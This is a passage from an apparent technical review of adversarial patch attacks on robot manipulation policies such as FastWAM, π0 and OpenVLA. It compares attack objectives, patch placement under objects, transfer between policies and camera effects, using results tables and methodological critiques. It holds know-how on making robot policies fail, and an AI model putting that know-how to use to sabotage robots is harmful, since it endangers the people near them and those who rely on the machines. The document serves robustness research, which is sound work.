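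A pasted patch that does fit the grid can change the encoder's features far beyond the area it covers. Lu and colleagues found that the share of the feature change lying outside the patch rose from under 1% before the encoder's attention layer to 71% after it. With a random patch, the share stayed under 1% after that layer.

### Changing the last vectors before the action

Like UPA-RFAS, OAPA needs white-box access only to a substitute policy, for which Liu's group used FastWAM. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (*Fast-WAM*, 2026) trained this world action model to predict future video as well as actions. In use, it skips the video prediction. It joins the camera images into one picture, encodes it once and passes the result to an action expert, which denoises a chunk of 32 actions in ten steps.

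Just before the action expert outputs numbers, it holds one vector for each of the 32 actions. Let H be all these vectors together for the clean images and H′ the same vectors with the patch in the scene. *One Patch, Many Policies* presents two versions of the attack, which differ in how they measure the change:

RMS version: D = ‖H′ − H‖ / ‖H‖

cosine version: D = 1 − cos(H′, H)

Each version searches for the pattern that makes its D as large as possible, averaged over the ten tasks of the Long suite. The attacker doesn't specify a wrong action, so one pattern can work on tasks that need quite different movements. RMS distance counts changes in a vector's length, which cosine distance ignores. For example, if the patch changes a clean vector (3, 4) to (6, 8), the vector doubles in length but keeps its direction, so the RMS distance is 1 and the cosine distance is 0. If the patch changes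 it to (−4, 3), the RMS distance is about 1.41 and the cosine distance is 1.

A patch that causes a large change inside the model doesn't always make the robot fail. Wu and colleagues found this when they developed PASA-KV, which attacks the layers where FastWAM's action expert reads the image. In these layers, the keys determine where the action expert reads, and the values determine what it reads there. They optimized a separate patch against each of the 30 layers and found that the size of the change in a layer correlated only moderately with the harm to the task (0.32 for keys and 0.53 for values). At one layer, a patch aimed at the keys alone reduced the success rate to zero, while a patch aimed at both keys and values left it at 91.5%.

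Only the readout comes between the last vectors and the action, so attacking those vectors avoids part of this problem, but not all of it. FastWAM's action expert uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, and each action has seven. If the readout is a single linear layer, as in many such networks, a vector can change in at least 1,017 independent directions without affecting the action. OAPA's objective rewards changes in those directions as much as changes that do affect the action.

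OAPA is also closer to DRIFT than it looks. DRIFT attacks the denoising velocity at the first step, and the readout computes that velocity from vectors like these. OAPA's formulas start from the initial noise, which suggests that it also uses the first denoising step. If so, the two objectives differ mainly by the readout layer.

### Results on five policies

Liu's group optimized the patches on FastWAM with images from the Long suite, then tested them on FastWAM and four other policies: OpenVLA-OFT, π0, Cosmos Policy and LaWAM. Cosmos Policy denoises actions and future states together. LaWAM is a world action model that predicts a compact representation of the future instead of video. *LaWAM* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports 98.6% success on LIBERO, close to the clean result in Liu's tests.

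The group rebuilt four earlier attacks on FastWAM, using the same images, patch size and position under the object. The table therefore compares the attacks' objectives, not the patches that earlier groups published. Each entry is the average success over the four suites, from 400 attempts.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | UPA-RFAS | TAPDreamer | DRIFT | PASA-KV | OAPA, RMS | OAPA, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
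| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 48.75% | 41.5% | 40.75% | 36.0% | 35.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 81.0% | 88.5% | 56.0% | 76.0% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 74.5% | 82.0% | 45.0% | 76.25% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 66.25% | 84.75% | 55.25% | 81.25% | 49.25% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 49.0% | 74.5% | 34.75% | 72.75% | 24.25% | 26.0% |

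A random patch causes a 33-point drop on FastWAM, more than half the drop from either version of OAPA. On the other policies it causes a drop of 7 to 17 points, roughly a tenth to a quarter of OAPA's. Some harm from an unoptimized pattern is unsurprising, because this is the largest physical patch so far and it lies where the arm has to work.

The averages hide large differences between suites. FastWAM succeeded in 55% of Spatial attempts with the random patch and 58% with the RMS patch, so optimizing the patch with full access to the policy did not make it more effective there. The cosine patch lowered Spatial success to 49%, but with 100 attempts the difference from the random patch could be due to chance. On the Object suite, which was also not used in the optimization, Cosmos Policy's success fell from 100% with the random patch to 8% and 7% with the two optimized patches.

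Success stayed fairly high on Goal, between 49% and 74% for every policy except π0. One reason may be that some Goal tasks, such as opening a drawer, involve no movable object that could cover the patch. Liu's group defines the patch's location in the tests loosely, as spatially associated with the target object, and doesn't explain where the patch went in such tasks.

Most attacks weaken on policies they weren't optimized against, but OAPA, which was optimized against FastWAM, left π0 with a lower success rate than FastWAM. Compared with the random patch, the RMS version lowered π0's success rate by 52 points and FastWAM's by 27. π0 has a different image encoder and no video training, and earlier patches made on OpenVLA had barely affected it, so this is the best evidence so far that one patch can transfer between very different policies. The group offers no specific explanation for why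 FastWAM was affected less.

DRIFT comes closest to OAPA on all four of the other policies, as expected if their objectives are nearly the same. The gaps on OpenVLA-OFT and Cosmos Policy are 4 to 6 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. OAPA's lead over DRIFT is clearer on LaWAM (14 to 19 points) and π0 (9 to 10 points). However, each figure seems to come from a single optimized patch, and Tae and Lee saw success rates vary enormously between patches from different random seeds.

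The retests give an idea of how much less effective pasted patches are in a real scene. TAPDreamer reduced FastWAM's success rate to zero as a pasted patch, but only to 41.5% as a square under an object. Wu and colleagues had cut FastWAM's success rate on the Long suite from 92.4% to zero with a 50-pixel PASA-KV patch at a fixed spot in the main camera's image. In the retest with the same objective, success on that suite was still 19%. Both retests also used a different patch size and a rival group's new implementation, so geometry is only one possible cause of the difference.

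TAPDreamer's patch outperformed a random patch by only 2 to 4 points on the four other policies. It targets one public image encoder, and its original transfer tests used policies that reuse that encoder.

Lu and colleagues also made UPA-RFAS and UADA patches on VLA policies and pasted them into FastWAM's images. Success was 76.55% with UPA-RFAS and 75.85% with UADA, only about 5 points below the random patch. In Liu's test, which used FastWAM itself to make the UPA-RFAS patch, success was 13.5 points below random.

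### Under the object or elsewhere on the table

To test whether placement matters, Liu's group laid the same finished patches at three fixed places on the table, each named for its position in the third-person view. Each cell gives average success for the RMS version, then the cosine version, again over 400 attempts per policy and patch.

| Policy | Lower left | Centre | Lower right | Under the object |
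|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 76.0% / 73.25% | 77.75% / 78.25% | 85.25% / 85.75% | 35.25% / 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 84.25% / 82.5% | 80.25% / 81.25% | 91.25% / 91.0% | 41.75% / 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 80.25% / 82.25% | 76.75% / 74.75% | 88.0% / 90.75% | 41.25% / 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 86.25% / 87.0% | 75.25% / 78.0% | 85.5% / 85.5% | 49.25% / 50.0% |
| π0 | 72.75% / 77.0% | 50.0% / 50.5% | 77.0% / 82.5% | 24.25% / 26.0% |

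Patches did the most harm under the object for every policy, lowering success by at least 24.5 percentage points more than at the next most harmful position. For FastWAM, placement mattered more than pattern. It succeeded 62.25% of the time with a random patch under the object, and at least 73.25% of the time with optimized patches elsewhere on the table.

Some of the gap may exist because Liu's group optimized the pattern only for places under objects. TAPDreamer's patch also failed when moved, but new patches optimized for the other corners were just as strong. A pattern optimized for the middle of the table might close much of the gap. The group also tested no random patch at the three other places, so it is unclear how much the optimized pattern adds there.

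The result still makes sense for a policy with a wrist camera. The gripper has to approach the object, so a patch under the object is bound to fill much of the wrist image during the grasp, while the arm may pass a patch elsewhere only briefly. The third-person view may matter too, because the policy has to use the part of the image around the patch to locate the bowl. Rendering the patch for one camera at a time would separate these effects.

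### Moving the patch to a different object

An attacker who can choose which part of a task fails has more control than one who can only cause failure. Six tasks in the Long suite have two movable target objects. In these tasks, Liu's group moved the finished patches from under the first object mentioned in the instruction to under the second, without changing their pattern. They ran ten attempts per task, or 60 for each combination of policy and patch.

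Across the five policies, the robot succeeded in 10 of 300 attempts with the RMS patch and 7 with the cosine patch. It succeeded in 33 with DRIFT, 90 with UPA-RFAS, 127 with PASA-KV and 142 with TAPDreamer. The group then checked whether, in the failed attempts with OAPA, the robot had still correctly handled the object with no patch under it.

| Policy | Successes with DRIFT, of 60 | Successes with OAPA (RMS / cosine), of 60 | Failed attempts in which the robot handled the unpatched object correctly (RMS / cosine) |
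|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 4 | 1 / 0 | 91.5% / 95.0% |
| LaWAM | 12 | 6 / 5 | 94.4% / 100% |
| Cosmos Policy | 4 | 1 / 1 | 100% / 98.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8 | 2 / 0 | 87.9% / 90.0% |
| π0 | 5 | 0 / 1 | 63.3% / 69.5% |

On average, the robot completed its work on the unpatched object in 87% of the failed attempts with the RMS patch and 90% with the cosine patch. Videos showed that most failures occurred while the robot was handling the object above the patch. The harm is therefore local for most policies, but less so for π0, which also mishandled the unpatched object in about a third of its failures.

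This experiment has no random patch, so it is hard to tell how much the optimized pattern affects which object the robot fails on. A plain square might also disturb only the object above it, though less often. The experiment also doesn't test a patch under the object that the robot handles first. In that case, the arm may get stuck there and never reach the other object, so both would fail and the attacker could not limit the failure to the chosen object.

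With OAPA, the attacker chooses which object to target by moving a sheet of paper, but doesn't control how the arm fails. The robot may miss the object, drop it or push it away.

### Printed patches

Liu's group printed both versions of the patch and tried them on a real robot. Section 5.5 of the paper reports that both disrupted manipulation tasks but leaves the set-up and results to the supplementary material. Without success rates in the main paper, this claim is weak evidence compared with the 400-attempt figures from simulation.

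*TAPDreamer* reports results from a real arm but does not make clear whether the patch was a physical object. Lu and colleagues tested each policy on putting a banana into a bowl with an SO-101, a small low-cost arm, in 50 trials per condition. With the patch, FastWAM's success rate fell from 92% to zero, and that of DreamWAM, another world action model, fell from 80% to 20%. Pictures of the test include a white patch of the same size, but the group reports no success rate for it. The paper's ethics statement describes all experiments as simulated, with changes made to the model's input images, so the patch on the SO-101 may have been software, like the overlay on the Piper arm in the PASA-KV tests.

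### Flat patches at a slant

A square on the table looks smaller when the camera views it at a shallower angle. In *Beyond the Patch* (March 2026), Lee, Yoon and colleagues measured how much this weakens an attack on a policy with only a wrist camera. They used a visuomotor policy, which maps images directly to movements and is much simpler than a VLA policy. It is a small image network, trained by trial and error, that steers a simulated gripper to a soup can and takes no written instruction.

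The experiment compared a flat patch with a mustard bottle that had an optimized pattern all around it. The flat patch was the top face of a thin slab, optimized with the same objective, renderer and training conditions as the bottle. Every test began from a position where the policy would reach the can without an attack. An attempt counted as a failure if the gripper didn't reach the can. A separate count recorded how often the gripper went to the patch or bottle instead, which was the attack's aim. In the table, a viewing angle of 0° means the camera looks straight down on the flat patch.

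| Viewing angle | Flat patch: failures | Bottle: failures | Flat patch: gripper goes to it | Bottle: gripper goes to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 77.0% | 79.0% | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| 10–20° | 74.4% | 80.0% | 61.4% | 74.0% |
| 20–30° | 66.8% | 77.0% | 54.8% | 62.0% |
| 30–40° | 65.0% | 74.0% | 46.4% | 64.0% |
| 40–50° | 56.6% | 70.0% | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| 50–60° | 51.8% | 62.0% | 27.0% | 51.0% |
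| 60–70° | 48.8% | 55.0% | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| 70–90° | 44.2% | 56.6% | 10.6% | 34.2% |

The flat patch became steadily less effective as the angle increased. The robot's task failure rate fell from 77.0% to 44.2%, and the patch almost stopped attracting the gripper. A decline is expected because the patch's visible area shrinks with the cosine of the angle, to half at 60° and about a sixth at 80°. The bottle also became less effective at steep angles, which flatness alone doesn't explain.

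A solid object has less advantage over a flat patch when the attacker only wants the task to fail than when the attacker wants to steer the robot. The average failure rate was 60.6% with the flat patch and 69.2% with the bottle, a gap of 8.6 points, while the average gap in steering was 18 points. Even at 60 to 70 degrees, where the flat patch should be at a severe disadvantage, the gap in failure rates was six points.

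The bottle's figures are also less precise than they look. Lee and colleagues describe 500 attempts per setting, but all the bottle's results below 70° are whole percentages, which would be very unlikely with 500 attempts and suggests there were only 100. If so, each result has a standard error of four to five points, and some of the differences between neighbouring angles are noise.

Neither object had a control with an unoptimized pattern. Another test by the same group suggests that the mere presence of an object did limited harm. When a bottle's pattern was optimized to disturb the policy but not to attract the gripper, the failure rate averaged only 15.2%, because the policy recovered once the bottle left the camera's view. The mustard bottle stayed in view by drawing the camera towards itself, and OAPA gets a similar benefit by lying under an object that the gripper has to approach.

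Because OAPA's patch lies under the object, the wrist camera may also be less likely to see it at a sharp slant. If the gripper comes down from above, as in many pick-up tasks, the camera looks almost straight down at the table when the patch appears largest. Lee's gripper started from many directions and could approach the flat patch edge-on. The fixed third-person camera usually views the table at a slant, but the angle barely changes during a task, so the optimization can adapt the pattern to it. Nobody has measured OAPA's effect at different camera angles, and the figures for a soup-can policy can't replace such a test.

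Lee's group also printed its patterns on a cube and a cylinder and placed them in front of a Fetch robot with a wrist camera. In four set-ups of 30 trials each, 60% to 77% of attempts failed, compared with 81% to 85% in simulation. They did not test a printed flat patch on the real robot, so the comparison between flat and solid objects comes only from simulation.

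## How patch size, placement and camera view change the outcome

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, a finished patch did far more harm when placed under an object than elsewhere on the table. Published attacks differ in placement, patch size, the camera that captures the patch, the policy and the objective, and usually in several of these at once.

The table compares the main cases. A square patch 32 pixels wide covers 2.0% of a 224×224-pixel image, one 50 pixels wide covers 5.0%, and one 64 pixels wide covers 8.2%. The last three columns give the share of all attempts that failed. These are averages over the four LIBERO suites, except in the bottom row, which covers two tasks on a real arm. The DRIFT figures are converted from the relative rates that Tae and Lee report.

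| Attack and policy | Camera attacked | Patch size | Placement | How the patch gets into the image | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA on OpenVLA, 2024–25 | third-person | 5.0% | clear of objects and arm | pasted | 23.5% | 28.3% | 100% |
| EDPA on OpenVLA, 2025 | third-person | 5.0% | may cover objects | pasted | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| EDPA on OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 | both, separate patches | 5.0% of each | may cover objects | pasted | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
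| EDPA on π0, 2025 | both, separate patches | 5.0% of each | may cover objects | pasted | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |
| VLA-Fool on OpenVLA, 2025 | third-person | not reported | among the objects | pasted | not reported | not tested | 75.4% |
| VLA-Fool on OpenVLA, 2025 | third-person | not reported | on the arm | pasted | not reported | not tested | 100% |
| Attention-placed patch on OpenVLA, 2026 | third-person | 3.5% | where attention is highest | pasted | not reported | not tested | 81.0% |
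| DRIFT on π0, 2026 | wrist | 2.0% | over the gripper | pasted | 5.0% | 8.4% | 99.8% |
| EDPA on π0, retested 2026 | wrist | 8.2% | over the gripper | pasted | 5.0% | not tested | 28.8% |
| DRIFT on π0.5, 2026 | wrist | 8.2% | over the gripper | pasted | 2.7% | 9.0% | 99.3% |
| TAPDreamer on FastWAM, 2026 | third-person | 13.1% | upper left corner | pasted | 2.4% | 18.6% | 100% |
| OAPA (cosine) on FastWAM, 2026 | both, one patch | 25 cm square | under the object | projected | 4.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
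| OAPA (cosine) on π0, 2026 | both, one patch | 25 cm square | under the object | projected | 7.0% | 23.8% | 74.0% |
| Printed patch on OpenVLA, 2026 | one overhead camera | 18 cm square | on a stand in the workspace | printed | 35% | not tested | 90% |

Five of the fourteen rows have no random patch for comparison, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from covering part of the image. The 81.0% figure for the attention-placed patch comes from an attacker who had 30 frames, and it may exclude attempts that OpenVLA would have failed without the patch.

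A physical patch's share of the image changes with the camera's distance and angle, unlike that of a patch pasted digitally into the image. OAPA's 25 cm square might fill about 7% of the third-person image when seen square-on from a metre away, and nearly all of the wrist camera's image just before the grasp.

Even for a pasted patch, the share of pixels it covers is only a rough guide to how much of the network's input it affects. OpenVLA cuts its image into 256 tiles, each 14 pixels wide. A 50-pixel square touches 16 to 25 of them (6 to 10%), depending on where its edges fall. The 42-pixel attention-placed patch lines up with the grid and touches nine (3.5%). Nobody has tested whether alignment with the tiles matters on OpenVLA. On FastWAM, a one-pixel misalignment is one possible reason TAPDreamer's patch stopped working in other corners.

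### Larger patches of the same kind

Wang and colleagues tested TMA, their attack that aims for a chosen action, with patches covering 3, 5, 7 and 10% of the image, or squares roughly 39, 50, 59 and 71 pixels wide. The target was movement along x. As the patch grew, the policy's output came closer to the target and the average failure rate rose. They explain that a larger patch gives the optimizer more room. They plotted these results without listing the numbers.

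How much of the rise in failures occurs above 5% depends on which patches they used. In their main results for the same attack, patches made from LIBERO images already caused 99.5% failures at 5%, so larger patches could add at most half a percentage point. Patches made from real recordings caused 68.7% failures at that size, so larger ones could raise the rate further.

Xu and colleagues ran a similar sweep for EDPA, the attack on visual features, with patches of 2, 4, 8 and 10% on OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. Failures increased with patch size on all three policies, though these results also appear only in a plot. The curves for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are more informative because OpenVLA fails every attempt at 5%.

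Both groups report results for noise patches only at 5%. A 10% patch hides five times as much of the scene as a 2% patch, which alone may explain some of the rise. Testing noise patches at every size would show whether the gap between optimized and random patches widens as they grow or whether both become more harmful at the same rate.

### The same area with a different objective

DRIFT on π0 has the smallest patch in the table and one of the highest failure rates. The rows around it differ in too many ways to show why, so comparisons in which one group kept the patch size and position the same are better evidence.

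Tae and Lee compared attacks on π0 using a 32-pixel patch over the gripper. The policy failed nearly every attempt with DRIFT but only 17.3% with their version of UADA, and EDPA did little harm even with a patch four times the area. In these tests, the attack's objective mattered far more than the patch's area. Some of the difference may come from how long each patch was optimized, since Xu's group had allowed EDPA up to a hundred times as many updates as Tae and Lee gave their version of it.

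Liu's group tested five kinds of attack, each with a 25 cm square patch under the object, and optimized all the patches on FastWAM. Failure rates with the weakest and strongest patches differed by 16 percentage points on FastWAM and 50 on π0. The choice of attack objective seems to matter most when a patch is used on a policy other than the one it was optimized for.

DRIFT's advantage on flow-matching policies may come partly from how errors carry through the denoising steps. Tae and Lee propose that errors cascade from step to step, and they tested this directly by giving π0 the patched image at one step and clean images at all the others. An error introduced at an early step first shrank, then grew about threefold, even though the network received only clean images after that step. They measured this in the predicted velocities and don't report task failures for the test, so it supports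 the mechanism but doesn't show that patching one step is enough to make the robot fail.

Patch area still matters when the attack objective stays the same. Tae and Lee needed a patch four times as large to break π0.5 as they had needed for π0.

### Random patches on the same policy in different papers

Random patches are not optimized, so differences in their effects should come from placement, the test protocol or chance. OpenVLA allows the best comparison because several groups tested it on the same four suites. Wang's and Xu's groups used a noise patch covering 5% of the image, while Han's group, which built DURA, used an ordinary picture.

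| Failure rate on OpenVLA | No patch, Wang | Noise, Wang | No patch, Xu | Noise, Xu | Ordinary picture, Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3% | 28.8% | 14.1% | 34.8% | 27.0% |
| Object | 11.6% | 14.8% | 12.0% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Goal | 20.8% | 21.0% | 26.9% | 37.9% | 26.0% |
| Long | 46.3% | 48.4% | 48.1% | 74.9% | 67.0% |
| Average | 23.5% | 28.3% | 25.3% | 46.7% | 39.5% |

The averages for noise differ by 18 points, which is more than the advantage many papers claim over a rival attack. Most of the gap is on the Object and Long suites. Han's picture did almost as much harm there as Xu's noise, so Wang's mild results look like the exception.

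Wang's group kept its patches clear of the objects and the robot, but Xu's group concedes that its patches may sometimes cover something important in the images used for optimization and retraining. The same would be true of test runs unless the group chose the patch positions by eye.

How often would a patch have to cover something essential to explain the gap? Suppose that covering it always ruins the attempt, and that otherwise Xu's noise does exactly as much harm as Wang's. If q is the share of attempts with something essential covered and r is Wang's failure rate with noise, Xu's failure rate should be

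f = q + (1 − q) · r

Solving 46.7% = q + (1 − q) · 28.3% for the averages gives q ≈ 26%. q is about 8% on the Spatial suite, 21% on Goal, 29% on Object and 51% on Long.

Those are large shares for a patch of this size. A 50-pixel square placed at random completely hides a 25-pixel-wide object away from the image's edges about 2% of the time and touches it about 18% of the time. With two essential objects in the scene, such as a can and a basket, the square touches at least one in roughly a third of cases, and with four in about half. Covering objects could therefore explain the whole gap only if partly hiding one nearly always made the task fail, so it more likely explains some of the gap. This estimate leaves out the times when a pasted patch hides the robot's arm as it passes behind the patch.

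Other differences could add to the effect. Both groups drew their noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of those values are below zero and about a sixth are above one, so software has to clip or rescale them before they become colours, and two programs may do this differently. The time limits may also differ, and a patch that slows the arm would hurt performance most on Long, where the gap is largest.

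A patch can also cause failures without covering anything. On Wang's Spatial tasks, the failure rate with a noise patch averaged 28.8%, but its standard deviation across the ten tasks was 24.2 points, compared with 10.2 without a patch. The patch must have raised failures a lot in some tasks and hardly at all in others. The bowl's position changes from task to task in this suite but the patch's does not, so the patch was probably near the bowl in some tasks and far from it in others.

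The effect of a random patch also depends on the policy and the task suite. With Liu's random square under the object, π0 lost only 2 points on Spatial but 41 on Long, while FastWAM lost 43 on Spatial. A random-patch result from one paper, suite or policy is therefore a poor substitute for a control in another.

### Patches among the objects and on the arm

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, November 2025) compares two patch placements in attacks on a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO. The patches are part of VLA-Fool, a collection of attacks on the instruction, the image or both. One kind of patch imitates a small object that might lie in the scene, such as a block or a tool, and the other goes on the robot's arm or gripper. Both are optimized to maximize the squared distance between the correct action and the action under attack.

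| Failure rate on OpenVLA | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-like patch | 64.0% | 66.8% | 77.8% | 94.6% |
| Patch on the arm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The arm is a plausible weak spot for OpenVLA because the model has to find its arm in the image, and a patch there may hide it. Fu and colleagues' VLA-Hijack experiments are consistent with this, since suppressing the real arm's features mattered more than adding a false arm.

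However, the comparison is hard to interpret because Yan and colleagues don't report the size of either patch, and the arm patch may simply have been bigger. They also didn't test a random patch in either position. In another of their tests, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white and needs no access to the model, caused an average failure rate of 84.9%. That is higher than the 75.4% they report for the optimized object-like patch (the four suites actually average 75.8%). OpenVLA may therefore have been failing because the image looked unfamiliar, regardless of the patch's pattern.

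It is also unclear how the patch on the arm moved. The paper's formula inserts the patch into a fixed region of the image, which the arm would soon leave. The paper describes this placement as a test of the policy's reliance on the robot's own view, although OpenVLA receives images only from the outside camera.

The protocol raises further doubts about the exact numbers. Five trials for each of ten tasks make 50 attempts per suite, which can only produce even percentages, so 66.8%, 77.8% and 94.6% must come from some other number of attempts. Yan's group also stopped attempts after 200 steps, while a common limit on Long is 520. Many of the failures behind the 94.6% rate on Long could therefore be attempts that ran out of time. The group does not report a failure rate without a patch, which would show whether this happened.

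### Does a second camera protect the policy?

Xu and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which use two cameras, resisted EDPA better than OpenVLA. They suggest that the extra visual information from several views may make a policy more robust, but note that the three policies also differ in other ways.

The experiment couldn't show a clean camera making up for an attacked one, because both images contained a patch.

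The policies also differ in their training, action output and access to the arm's measured position, and any of these could explain the result. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 both have two cameras, so the number of cameras can't explain why OpenVLA-OFT did worse. On Object, EDPA raised failures above the level of random noise by nearly the same amount on both, 36.4 points on OpenVLA-OFT and 35.2 on π0. The difference comes mainly from Goal, where the increases were 75.7 and 26.8 points, and from Long, where π0 already failed half its attempts with noise.

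DRIFT reports that π0 failed almost every attempt when the wrist image contained a patch, even though the third-person image was clean. This strongly challenges the idea that a second camera can serve as a backup.

FastWAM receives images from two cameras, but it failed every attempt when TAPDreamer's patch appeared only in the third-person image.

When a patch appears in only one camera's image, the clean image from the other can help only if the policy can identify which one is reliable. The two cameras always filmed the same scene at the same moment during training, so the policy probably never had to learn to handle conflicting images. FastWAM's encoder receives both images as one picture, so a patch in one can also affect how the other is encoded.

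A second camera gives an attacker another view in which to place a patch. It may still help against someone who can reach only one view, if the policy depends mostly on the other, but no published experiment with an optimized patch has found such a policy.

### A wrist camera a few centimetres out of place

Policies can depend strongly on the wrist view even without an attack. In *WARP-VLA* (October 2026), Lee, Shin and colleagues moved the simulated wrist camera by 2, 4 or 6 cm, with or without a small tilt, and changed nothing else. (This Lee did not work on DRIFT or the patterned mustard bottle.) They tested fourteen camera positions at each distance, for 560 attempts on LIBERO. The table also includes NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 policy and LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of the benchmark.

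| Success rate | Original position | 2 cm, up to 3° | 4 cm, up to 6° | 6 cm, up to 9° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on LIBERO | 95.2% | 90.5% | 20.9% | 6.1% |
| GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO | 92.1% | 86.1% | 26.1% | 11.8% |
| π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus | 82.7% | 72.2% | 11.2% | 2.9% |

The third-person camera did not move, and its image could have been enough to do the tasks, as the high success rate of OpenVLA-OFT's third-person-only version suggests. π0.5 evidently uses the wrist image for information it could in principle get from the third-person image, and it doesn't switch to that image when the wrist image becomes misleading.

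Videos from a real arm suggest that the policy positioned the gripper so that the object appeared in the same place in the wrist image as during training. Because the camera had moved, the object was no longer between the fingers. This would also explain the sudden drop between 2 and 4 cm. The gripper in LIBERO opens about 8 cm, so an error of 2 cm can still leave a small object between the fingers, while an error of 4 cm puts one finger on top of it.

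Lee and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real xArm6 arm with two outside cameras and one wrist camera. They built nine altered mounts for the wrist camera. Even with both outside views unchanged, π0.5's success rate fell from 78% with the original mount (50 attempts) to an average of 36.7% with the altered ones (450 attempts).

WARP-VLA is an adapter that corrects the wrist camera's features and leaves the policy unchanged. It raised π0.5's average success over the three simulated distances from 39.2% to 78.3%, which suggests that the wrist features caused most of the drop in success. On the real arm the gain was smaller, from 36.7% to 48.7%.

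Moving the camera changes the geometry of the whole image, while a patch changes a small part of it, so these results don't measure vulnerability to patches. They do make DRIFT's result less surprising. They also point to a practical obstacle for a sticker on the gripper, since a camera mounted a few centimetres off would capture the sticker at different pixels than the attacker planned.

### One failure rate for different behaviour

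Robots can behave very differently even when their failure rates are all near 100%. Wang's group sometimes saw the gripper leave the camera's view under UPA, while TMA aimed at x shrank the arm's range of motion along that axis. Under DRIFT, the gripper closed on nothing and the arm travelled farther than in a normal run. When the wrist camera was far out of place, Lee's group saw a policy with the WARP-VLA adapter find the object but open the gripper too early.

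Normalized action discrepancy (NAD), the deviation as a share of the largest possible one, looks like a way to tell these cases apart, but it can't identify an arm that stands still. Let the correct movement along an axis be y, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let the attacked policy output 0. The deviation is |y| and the largest possible one is 1 + |y|, so

NAD = |y| / (1 + |y|)

A complete freeze can score as low as a mild disturbance. A frozen arm scores 23% if the correct movement is 0.3, and 9% if it is 0.1, as it might be during a careful approach. If the arm should be still anyway, freezing scores zero.

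Tae and Lee measured an average NAD of 8.5% for π0 under DRIFT, with nearly every task failed. An arm that froze when it should have been moving slowly would have about the same NAD and failure rate. For a person standing next to the robot, though, an arm that stays still is very different from one that moves 40 cm in the wrong direction.

Combined with task completion and NAD, the distance the gripper travels, which Jang's group recorded, would distinguish an arm that stands still from one that heads the wrong way or one that nearly succeeds but runs out of time.

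### An experiment with one policy, one objective and two cameras

Measuring the effect of camera view requires keeping the policy and attack objective the same. π0 would be a good choice of policy because its weights are public, it uses both third-person and wrist cameras, and DRIFT's objective is known to work on it. Experimenters would optimize one patch for the third-person image, one for the wrist image, and a pair for both together, with every patch covering the same fraction of its image. They would place the third-person patch clear of the objects and the arm, and test a random patch in every condition.

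Each optimized condition needs several patches from different random seeds, because Tae and Lee's UADA patches varied so much between seeds that testing only one per condition could reverse the result. Testing five optimized patches and one random patch for each of the three conditions takes 7,600 attempts, with 400 for each patch and 400 without a patch.

DRIFT shows that a patch in only the wrist camera's view is enough to defeat π0. The effect of a patch in only the fixed, third-person camera's view is unknown. If that patch also causes near-total failure, an attacker can defeat the policy through either camera. If π0 mostly keeps working, the policy relies on its wrist camera, and a patch that only the third-person camera can capture would be a much smaller threat.

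Comparing Kim's two versions of OpenVLA-OFT would test more directly whether adding a camera makes a given policy safer. One version takes only the third-person image, and the other also takes a wrist image. Researchers could optimize a patch for the third-person image of each version and leave the wrist image clean. The two versions share a base model and a way of producing actions, so a lower failure rate for the two-camera version would be evidence that the added camera protects the policy.
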